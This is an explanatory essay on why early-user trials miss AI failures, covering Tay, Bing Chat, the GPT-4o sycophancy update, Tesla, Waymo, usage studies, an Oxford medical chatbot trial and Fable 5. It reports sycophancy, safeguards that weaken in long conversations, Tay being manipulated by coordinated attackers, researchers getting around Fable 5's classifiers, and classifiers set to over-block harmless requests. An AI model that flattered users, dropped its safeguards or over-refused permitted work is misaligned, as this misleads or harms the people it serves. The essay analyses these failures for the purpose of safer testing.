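Research reactors and dust rigs ease the trade-off by exposing units to harsh conditions in a setting where a failure does less harm. But research reactors cannot reproduce every effect of a full core or every bent assembly in a working reactor, so the first reloads are still partly a trial. The South Ukraine plant had loaded 126 reload assemblies before inspectors found the damaged grids.

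## 2016 to 2025: AI failures missed by trials with early users

AI developers often release a new system to a limited group first and judge it partly by that group's experience. Like trials of new nuclear fuel, these trials may miss a defect because early users may never create the conditions in which the system fails.

### Where the comparison with hardware fails

Every copy of a released model contains the same numbers, learned in training, so a defect in one copy is in all of them. No copy can have a hidden flaw of its own like the F-111's cracked fitting, so developers need no scatter factor to allow for differences between copies. However, a new version can differ from the one people tested, and a model can answer the same question differently on two attempts because its word choice is partly random.

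An AI model doesn't wear out with use. Its parameters are the same for its ten-millionth question as for its first, so a hundred people using it for an hour each will reveal as much as one person using it for a hundred hours, provided they do the same things with it. This doesn't hold within a single long conversation, where a model's behaviour can change as the text grows.

Developers can withdraw a model within hours or days, whereas the Australian air force had to buy thirty new sets of wings for its training aircraft. Fast withdrawal limits the damage from letting the public find a defect, but it does not undo what people have already done on the model's advice. It may also tempt a company to skip a careful trial.

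People also respond to a system's weaknesses, unlike a gust of wind, which is no stronger because a wing has a weak spot. Someone who discovers a weakness in a chatbot can exploit it again and tell others. Adversarial use means people trying to make a system fail or cause harm.

Suppose one ordinary message in a million triggers a fault. A trial of 10,000 ordinary messages has a 1% chance of including one. After release, someone searches for such a message, finds one and posts it online, and by evening one message in a thousand is a copy. The failure rate is now a thousand times what a perfectly representative trial would have measured that morning. No sample of earlier use could have represented the evening's messages, because the discovery changed what people sent.

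Users who mean no harm also find new purposes for a system as it improves, including some its developers never tested.

### Tay meets a coordinated attack

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), an apology published two days later, describes how developers built many filters and ran extensive studies with diverse groups of users. They also stress-tested the chatbot under various conditions, "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience".

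Microsoft also had a much larger lead unit, its XiaoIce chatbot, which about 40 million people in China were already using. XiaoIce's success led the company to wonder whether a similar product would work in a very different culture.

Tay began repeating and then producing racially and politically charged messages within hours, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft took Tay offline and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of people who had exploited a vulnerability during the first 24 hours. It wrote that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

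The main difference was how people used the chatbot. People in a user study usually try to have a normal conversation, while the attackers were trying to make Tay produce offensive tweets. XiaoIce had an enormous number of users, but Microsoft mentions no comparable attack on it. If there was none, another 40 million friendly users would not have revealed the weakness. XiaoIce also operated in a different country from Tay, with a different online culture.

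A representative trial of the same size as the user studies would probably have missed the vulnerability in Tay. A few hundred people drawn at random from Twitter might have included one or two troublemakers, but they would have had no audience and nobody to coordinate with. A few people hired to attack Tay would have been more likely to find the vulnerability, but they might also have missed it, because Microsoft had already thought about abuse and overlooked this kind. By its own account, Microsoft did not ignore any warning.

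Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, concluded that a company cannot fully predict misuse without learning from mistakes, and that it needs to test AI systems with many people, often in public. He was probably right that no private team will think of everything. But a company can begin with a small group of attackers and let more people in gradually, so the limits of private testing don't justify opening the first test to all of Twitter.

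Developers now commonly hire people to attack a model before its release, a practice known as red teaming. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes red teaming by both staff and outsiders for the company's most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product. These trials are deliberately harsh. Their results don't show how often attacks will succeed in public, since that also depends on how many people attack and how quickly they share what they find.

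### Bing Chat and the long conversation

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and opened it to selected users. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, an account of the first week, says they came from over 169 countries.

Some of these early users used Bing for social entertainment, which Microsoft said it "didn't fully envision", according to OnMSFT. A few sessions lasted more than two hours, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023). Microsoft admitted that when users asked 15 or more questions in one conversation, the chatbot could "become repetitive or be prompted/provoked" into giving unhelpful answers or using the wrong tone. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* called this description very diplomatic.

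A chatbot can fail late in a conversation even though its parameters never change. With each new message, the model also receives the conversation so far. By the twentieth question, its input includes the nineteen earlier questions and its answers to them. If one of those answers was odd or hostile, the model may continue in the same style, and each such answer makes another more likely.

A large trial can miss a fault that appears only in long sessions. If the fault appears only after the fifteenth question and testers ask five questions per session, as someone using a search engine might, 10,000 sessions would include 50,000 questions without exposing it. Fifty sessions of twenty questions would include only 1,000 questions, but 250 of them would come after the fifteenth in their session.

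Microsoft responded by capping each conversation at six turns, and planned to raise the limit later. The US Air Force had similarly restricted the B-47 by banning low-level flying. Both restrictions kept the product out of the conditions in which it failed. In May, Microsoft (2023) removed the waiting list and opened the preview to everyone.

The limited preview worked, since it revealed the fault in about a week, almost three months before the service opened to everyone. Any testing before the preview had either missed the fault or not led Microsoft to fix it. Preview users again differed from earlier testers in how they used the product, this time in how long their conversations were and why they had them. Microsoft's remark about social entertainment suggests that the earlier testing had given no warning of the fault. A representative trial of modest size would very probably have revealed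 it, because long conversations required no special skill and many preview users had them within days.

Long conversations remained a problem for later, more capable systems. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

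This failure is more dangerous than Bing's odd tone, and short tests are especially likely to miss it. A tester who asks one question and sees the hotline number would record a pass. The people who talk to a chatbot for hours about their distress are the ones who most need the safeguard to keep working.

OpenAI now reports specifically on long conversations. According to The Decoder, the company later claimed that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI measured this itself on deliberately difficult cases, so the failure rate of under 5% doesn't apply to long conversations in general. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced further changes meant to help ChatGPT recognise a risk that emerges gradually from small cues.

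### Tesla's safest drivers

Tesla chose the early users of Full Self-Driving Beta by how carefully they drove. The system could steer, brake and accelerate on city streets, but the driver had to watch constantly and take over when necessary.

Tesla calculated a safety score for each owner from events such as hard braking, following too closely and aggressive turning. In October 2021 it began offering the software to owners who had paid for it and had a perfect score, and planned to offer it to owners with lower scores later. Electrek reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wanted the safest drivers to get it first. However, an investor with a score of 37 also received the software, so the selection was not strict.

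| Date | Who could use the beta |
|---|---|
| Before October 2021 | About 2,000 people, mostly employees and devoted owners |
| October 2021 | Owners with a score of 100, then 99 and below |
| Mid-September 2022 | More than 160,000 owners, with the required score lowered to 80 |
| 24 November 2022 | Anyone in North America who had bought it |

The first row comes from Carscoops, the second from InsideEVs and the third from MobileSyrup. Reuters' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta now available to all in North America* (2022) reported the last step.

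Twelve weeks after that step, Tesla recalled the software in 362,758 cars. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists four situations in which a car might break traffic laws or customs before the driver intervened:

- driving through certain junctions on a traffic light that had been yellow for some time
- stopping too briefly at certain stop signs, particularly when nobody else was at the junction
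- adjusting speed in certain zones where the limit changed
- going straight on from certain lanes marked only for turning

The evidence does not support the idea that ordinary drivers exposed faults that cautious early users had hidden, although the order of events suggests it. The recall covered every version of the beta up to the corrected one, and Tesla estimated that 100% of the cars had the defect. Tesla found 18 warranty claims that might be related, all received by 12 September 2022, ten weeks before the general release.

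Michigan Public (2023) reported that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, also found the problem in its own tests while investigating Tesla's software. NHTSA raised its concerns with Tesla on 25 January 2023. Neither account mentions an increase in complaints from less careful drivers.

The four faults were mostly in how the software drove, which would be the same whatever the owner's score. The clearest exception is speed, because drivers could set how far above or below the limit the car would travel. Careful drivers may also have taken over sooner, before a fault led to a crash. Selecting careful drivers could therefore have hidden the consequences of the faults without hiding the faults. There is little evidence of this, however, because Tesla knew of no related injuries or deaths even after the general release.

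Early users may have seen these faults without considering them faults, which could explain why a fleet this large produced only eighteen claims. A driver might find it convenient when the car barely pauses at an empty junction, since many people drive that way themselves. NHTSA's testers judged the same behaviour against traffic law.

Some of the 18 claims may have described these faults, but there is no evidence that Tesla recognised a warning and ignored it. Even in February 2023, the company did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and called the recall voluntary. A trial with more typical drivers might not have settled this disagreement, but a few testers with a list of traffic rules could have recorded the behaviour directly. Tesla fixed the software with an update over the internet.

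### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. The new version was too eager to please, which AI researchers call sycophancy. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

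OpenAI's staff watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night they changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The fault came from training. OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the developers tested it separately.

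OpenAI checked the combined model in several ways before release. Offline tests, which use prepared questions and no live users, generally looked good. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked with the model at length, and some felt its behaviour was slightly off. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares how two versions perform with different groups, and the small number of real users who received the new version seemed to like it.

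### Why approval ratings could not reveal flattery

An A/B test compares versions by what people do and how they rate the answers. It works for faults that annoy people, such as slow or wrong answers, but flattery pleases them, so it raises the score.

Suppose users approve of 70% of the old version's answers. The new version flatters the user in one answer out of ten, and users approve of 85% of those. Its other answers are as good as the old version's, so overall approval rises to 71.5%. That difference could easily be chance with 1,000 ratings for each version. A larger test, with 100,000 ratings for each, would give overwhelming evidence that users preferred the new version and so make OpenAI more confident in the wrong choice.

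Users also rate an answer before they know its consequences. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls the idea brave and regret following the advice a month later, but the rating stays in the data.

A single user usually cannot detect the flattery. If two brothers quarrel and each asks ChatGPT who is right, it may tell each that he is. Both answers can look fair until somebody compares them. An evaluator can test for this by presenting the same dispute from both sides and checking whether the verdict changes.

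OpenAI had also used the same kind of rating in training and in the test. The developers adjusted the model to earn more approval, then took the approval it earned in testing as a sign that the adjustment had worked. The test could not independently check whether approval was a good goal.

Bing Chat had shown signs of the same problem earlier. Users gave its answers a thumbs-up 71% of the time in the same week that Microsoft reported the chatbot's failures in long conversations. The ratings probably reflected ordinary searches accurately, but they didn't explain why the rare bad conversations went wrong.

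### Testers' doubts against good scores

OpenAI released an update that had good scores, even though some testers had vague misgivings about it. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers (Willison, 2025).

The decision is easier to understand from the developers' point of view. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, developers often find that a model seems odd but struggle to identify what is wrong, so relying on such impressions feels risky. The newsletter estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release. The testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

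How much weight their doubts deserved depends on how often such doubts are right. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. When they feel uneasy, the chance of a serious fault is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.27), or about 23%. A good A/B result would normally lower that figure. But if the suspected fault is flattery, the model would do well in the A/B test whether or not it had the fault, so the figure should stay at 23%. (OpenAI has not published the real rates.)

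OpenAI could have delayed the release and asked what had made the testers uneasy, rather than guessing which of the two kinds of evidence to trust. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related subjects such as emotional reliance, but none of its tests before release measured sycophancy.

The four kinds of difference explain little about why the A/B test missed the flattery. The people in it were real users of the real model, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they were unusual. The model probably flattered them, but OpenAI was not measuring flattery. A representative test therefore missed the defect, and one ten times the size with the same measurements would have missed it too. The F-111's inspectors similarly examined the cracked fitting with three methods that could not detect its crack.

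The offline tests seem to have differed from how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. Flattery can do far more harm when someone asks whether to trust their family than when they ask for a spreadsheet formula.

In this case OpenAI had a warning and overruled it. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat faults in behaviour as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. These volunteers may be more attentive than the average user, but they may also use ChatGPT differently.

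OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use, and that developers therefore need to follow tests with limited, monitored use that they can interrupt. It had just done this with an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. Staff noticed unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed, paused access, wrote new tests based on what they had seen, and restored access after strengthening the safeguards.

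### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

Waymo runs a self-driving taxi service. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes the car also sends a request for a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply.

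Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment and that they worked well in smaller outages. They also mostly worked on 20 December, when the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But so many cars sent confirmation requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars stood still at junctions while they waited.

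In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service, Waymo (2026) reports that the first traffic lights failed around noon and that the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests began to far exceed their usual level at about 5 pm. At 5.55 pm the company suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

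Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) both refer to more than 1,500 stalled cars, apparently because they counted stops as cars.

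The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), is harsher. It reports that a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to a fire and at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes it missed many others because city staff were too busy to record them.

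### Why a small fleet could cope

Waymo's cars shared a limited number of remote operators, just as the bakery's vans shared a main fuse. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds per request and so can answer 120 an hour. Each car makes one request every two hours on an ordinary day and four an hour in a blackout. The company hires slightly more operators than it needs for ordinary days.

| | Early fleet | Large fleet |
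|---|---|---|
| Cars | 20 | 800 |
| Operators | 1 | 4 |
| Requests they can answer per hour | 120 | 480 |
| Requests per hour on an ordinary day | 10 | 400 |
| Requests per hour in a blackout | 80 | 3,200 |

The early fleet copes with the blackout because it must have at least one operator, who has almost nothing to do on ordinary days. The large fleet keeps its operators busy, so it has little spare capacity. In a blackout, its queue grows until about 680 of the 800 cars are waiting. The 120 cars still moving then make 480 requests an hour, which is as many as the operators can answer.

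These figures are invented, and Waymo's actual backlog was much less severe. KQED reports that the company employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43 cars. However, SFCTA says Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio when the city's supervisors asked for it in March 2026. The company told them it can add operators as demand changes.

Stalled cars can also block one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noticed this in pictures of robotaxis from that evening. An operator who handles one car at a time may release a car that still can't move because the one in front of it needs help first.

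The main difference was therefore scale, but the environment also contributed. In earlier outages, fewer cars would have met dark signals at the same time, so the checks could work even with a larger fleet. Waymo cites over 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving, but hardly any of those miles can have been driven during a blackout across a third of a city with hundreds of its cars on the road.

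A trial with a small fleet and its own operator would not have revealed the backlog, however many outages it went through. But Waymo could have found the weakness without a large fleet on the streets, either by comparing the number of requests in a smaller outage with the number its operators could answer, or by sending them simulated requests from 800 cars. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' own software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

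### Earlier warnings and later changes

Waymo called the combination of circumstances a novel challenge, and there is no evidence that anyone had warned it about the backlog of confirmation requests. Emergency services had warned, however, that stalled driverless cars could delay them. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* says that city officials documented dozens of cases in which driverless cars stopped and obstructed traffic in the months before the state approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023.

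The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, during an earlier emergency in the city. According to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. The incident was small, but it showed that emergency crews might not be able to reach the company when they needed it.

Waymo has since enabled its cars to identify when they are in a blackout area, so that they send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. The company also told the supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added. A 2024 state law requires that, by 1 July 2026, operators of driverless cars let emergency crews reach a human within 30 seconds.

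Although an update can change how the cars drive within days, it cannot remove a car already blocking a street. Most reports to the city came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. According to KQED, Waymo counted 62 retrievals by its roadside staff or tow trucks, and two cases in which emergency workers moved a car.

Waymo told the commission that the outage had raised no safety or reliability issues that needed to be addressed in the current proceeding. San Francisco disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Koopman went further in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), arguing that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could also disable the mobile network. In December the cars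 could still reach the operators, though they had to wait for an answer, so their performance that evening is a poor guide to what they would do without a connection.

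## 2025 and 2026: how test users and early users of AI differ from the public

AI developers now publish figures, drawn from millions of real conversations, that show how a system's early users differ from people who join later. These figures mostly describe what people ask for. A medical trial run from Oxford came closer to measuring a defect by testing how much worse a model performs when an ordinary person uses it.

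### Who joined ChatGPT later, and what they asked for

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and by July 2025 about 700 million people used it each week. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, studied how that use had changed. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model sorted the messages by purpose and topic, so no researcher read them. To estimate gender, the team matched the first names of a separate sample of 1.1 million users to public lists, leaving out names that the lists did not clearly link to men or women.

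| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Active users with typically masculine names | About 80% (first few months) | 48% (June 2025) |
| Messages unrelated to work | 53% (June 2024) | 73% (June 2025) |
| Writing and editing | 36% (July 2024) | 24% (a year later) |
| Seeking information | 14% (July 2024) | 24% (a year later) |
| Technical help, including programming | 12% (July 2024) | About 5% (a year later) |

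Only the first row includes data from the launch. The data on purpose and topic begin about eighteen months later, when ChatGPT was already a mass product, so they probably leave out part of the change.

The comparison between countries also starts late. From May 2024 to May 2025, use grew disproportionately in countries with incomes of $10,000 to $40,000 per head. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that Africa and Asia have had the fastest relative growth since July 2023. Growth rates tend to be highest where few people used a product before, so fast growth in these regions does not mean that most new users live there. But more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English.

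Later updates show the same broadening. In the first quarter of 2026, people with typically feminine names made up over half of the users whose gender OpenAI could infer, according to *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that users over 35 now send a larger share of messages in almost every country. In France and Czechia, their share rose by more than ten percentage points in a year. The age figures cover only people who had told OpenAI their age.

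### The same people change what they do

Chatterji and colleagues found that most of the shift toward non-work messages came from people changing their own habits, although newer groups of users did send a higher share of them. Among users who had joined by June 2024, the non-work share rose almost exactly as it did among all users.

A developer could recruit a representative group of people and still get an unrepresentative trial, because those people would later use the product differently. B-47 crews likewise began flying low years after the bomber entered service. OpenAI measured how quickly use changes in a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first 28 days. The count of kinds of task is a running total, which can only rise, so it does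 not prove that anyone's daily use became more varied, but it suggests that a trial of a few weeks would miss about half the kinds of task its participants eventually try.

Suppose a fault affects one non-work message in a million and no work messages. In June 2024 people sent about 238 million non-work messages a day, so the fault would have appeared about 238 times a day. A year later it would have appeared 1,911 times a day, eight times as often. Growth in total traffic accounts for a factor of 5.8 in that increase, and the shift toward non-work messages accounts for a factor of only 1.4.

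Early use was therefore a fair guide to the failure rate for a category as broad as "unrelated to work", and the main problem was the number of failures. The shares of narrower categories changed more. Messages about images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7% of the total within a year, so a fault that occurred only in those messages would have affected more than three times the share of all messages.

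### Who is missing from the figures

Chatterji and colleagues left out banned accounts, people who gave their age as under 18, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, and anyone who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. They also left out deleted conversations and business accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a page of regularly updated figures, still excludes business use and the company's programming tool Codex.

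Most of these exclusions protect privacy or keep the subject manageable. But banned users probably include many of the people who were trying to cause harm, and minors may be more vulnerable than adults. This data therefore can't be used to determine which users a safety trial should include.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) provides a partial check from outside OpenAI. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country. When the researchers grouped conversations by topic without using OpenAI's categories, they found uses those categories had hidden, such as translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan.

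They also found that conversations in which people express themselves, rather than ask for information or a piece of work, had grown from a few per cent of the total to about a fifth or more in each country. This change also occurred within individual users. OpenAI's study showed a smaller rise, from just under 8% of messages to 13.8% in a year, but it counted messages instead of conversations and covered a shorter period.

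The participants all did paid tasks online, and two-thirds were men, so they don't represent their countries. But test questions written in English about office work would have missed much of what these people did.

### Experienced users get better results

Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, sampled conversations from one week in February 2026 and compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users were seven percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work. The tasks whose users had been signed up longest, on average, included AI research and startup fundraising, while those with the newest users included writing haikus, checking sports scores and choosing food for a party.

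Experienced users' conversations also succeeded more often, by about five percentage points. Part of this difference was due to their choice of tasks. It fell to about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, and was about four points when Anthropic also allowed for the model, country and type of use.

Practice may have taught these people to write better requests. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also have been more skilled from the start, or that people who got poor results may have left before the six months were up. Another reason for caution is that Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

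For a developer judging a trial, the direction of the difference matters more than its cause. Whether early users learned their skill through use or already had it, they will succeed more often than someone who has just opened an account. The four-point gap is small, but it is an average over many tasks, most of them presumably easy to explain to a chatbot. The gap can be much larger when people do not know which facts matter.

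### The Oxford trial of medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Their paper, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, appeared in Nature Medicine in 2026, but the trial ran from August to October 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions each patient might have.

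The researchers then assigned participants at random to four groups, each designed to resemble the adult population. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o (340 people), Llama 3 (343) or Command R+ (314). The control group of 301 could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each person responded to one or two scenarios by choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind the choice, until every group had given 600 answers.

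The researchers also gave each model the full scenario and the same questions, with no person involved, 60 times per scenario.

| | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the best action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they did worse at naming a condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which means it did so in up to about 48% of answers.

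The table's middle column shows that the information went missing in two places. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but in conversation they mentioned one only about 69% of the time. Participants then included a relevant condition in their final answer at most half as often as the models had mentioned one. Command R+ scored lowest alone and highest in conversation, although the differences in conversation could be due to chance.

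To see why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant supplied more later in only seven of those. The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. Chatbots told one person to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care.

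Participants also had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had copied down everything the chatbot mentioned.

The scoring may explain part of the gap between the models and the participants. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, which favored longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The scoring can't explain why people with chatbots did worse than people without them, since both groups answered in the same way.

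The participants were also only pretending to be ill. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to describe it well. All three models are now old, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical knowledge, but they leave open whether this would help the public. Better knowledge alone would not fix a conversation in which the patient never mentions the important symptom, although a model that asked better questions might.

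### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict the result

Developers often measure medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions from licensing exams. The researchers gave the models 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above the human pass mark of 60%. But in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

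An exam question contains every fact needed to answer it, in a single message. In a conversation, the model must also get those facts from someone who may not know that they matter, and then make the answer clear to that person. Testing a model with a complete message leaves out both steps. This failure appeared in fairly ordinary conversations, whereas the weakening of ChatGPT's safeguards described earlier took many messages to develop.

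Simulated patients seem to offer a solution. The researchers gave another language model the scenario and told it to play the patient, talk to the chatbot, and then answer the two questions. They ran this ten times for each combination of scenario and model, for a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their results also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. A ten-point rise in the simulated score for choosing an action went with a rise of only two to three points among people, and the simulated and human scores for naming conditions showed no relationship.

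The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. The researchers therefore learned little more from ten runs than from one. Real participants asked leading questions, held facts back to test the chatbot, or trusted it because it seemed confident. A simulation that included this variety might do better, but its designers would first have to learn from real people what to include.

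A trial with just twenty members of the public would have revealed the problem. About seven of them would have named a relevant condition after using one of these chatbots, while the model alone would have named one in about nineteen of twenty cases. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The defect was so common that testers could miss it only by leaving ordinary people out. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers test medical chatbots with real users before releasing them to the public.

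### One model, two products

Developers of the most capable models now sometimes give a few selected organisations a version that the public never uses. Both the users and the product may differ from those in the general release, even though the limited release can look like a trial for it.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software against attack, and released Claude Fable 5 to the general public.

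| | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A few vetted organisations | The public |
| Purpose | Defensive cybersecurity | General use |
| Safeguards | Fewer | The strongest Anthropic had applied to any model |

The main additional safeguards in Fable 5 are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that might help someone attack computers. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. Since July, blocked requests have gone to an older model, Opus 4.8, so some of what the public sees in Fable 5 comes from that model.

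Whether Mythos 5's record applies to Fable 5 depends on the defect, as it did with the bakery's first van. If Mythos 5 often misreads a certain programming language, Fable 5 probably does too, because they have the same parameters. But experience with Mythos 5 doesn't show how often Fable 5's classifiers interrupt an honest programmer or how well they resist someone trying to evade them. Its use by a few security teams also doesn't show how the model responds to a worried parent. Both products came out on the same day, so the partners could not have served as early users of this model before its general release.

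Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models. The US government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access returned the next day.

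The suspension is weak evidence about how testers differ from the public, because professional researchers found the weakness. Anthropic also reports that several less capable models could produce the same results, and that the method exposed none of the special abilities the safeguards were meant to guard. This is the company's own assessment, although it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Public use has sometimes exposed faults that developers' own testers missed, as with Tay, but outside experts can find them too.

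Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The Fable 5 that returned in July therefore differed slightly from the version people had used in June, so the record from the first three days was a little out of date.

### Replaying old conversations

A developer with an existing product can bring a test closer to real use by replaying old conversations. Engineers take a stored conversation, remove the last answer, and have the unreleased model write a new one. They can then check thousands of answers for a particular fault before releasing the model. The users' requests contain the spelling mistakes, missing facts and odd purposes that test writers tend to leave out.

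Replaying stored conversations could have helped catch the flattery in the GPT-4o update, because those conversations would have included requests for personal advice. But it would have helped only if someone had checked the answers for flattery, and not just for whether users would like them.

Old conversations also don't include uses that people took up later. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of messages about media rose sharply in April 2025, after OpenAI gave ChatGPT better image tools. The share later eased but stayed higher than before. A replay of March's conversations would have included very few such requests. Engineers can give extra weight to rare requests in old traffic, but not to kinds of request that nobody has made yet.

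The user's messages in a stored conversation are also fixed, and the second was a reply to the old model's first answer. If the new model asks a useful question instead, the user isn't there to answer it. Replay can therefore test one answer at a time, but it can't show how the rest of the conversation would have gone. In the Oxford trial, much of the information was lost in the exchange between person and model, so replay would probably have revealed only part of that failure.

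Finally, the developer has to choose which conversations to replay. If it leaves out the same people as OpenAI's usage study did, the test will contain few messages from banned users and none from people who gave their age as under 18. Including everyone the study left out might make the test more representative, but the developer would then be using messages that some people had deleted or had asked the company not to use.

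### When a model can recognise a test

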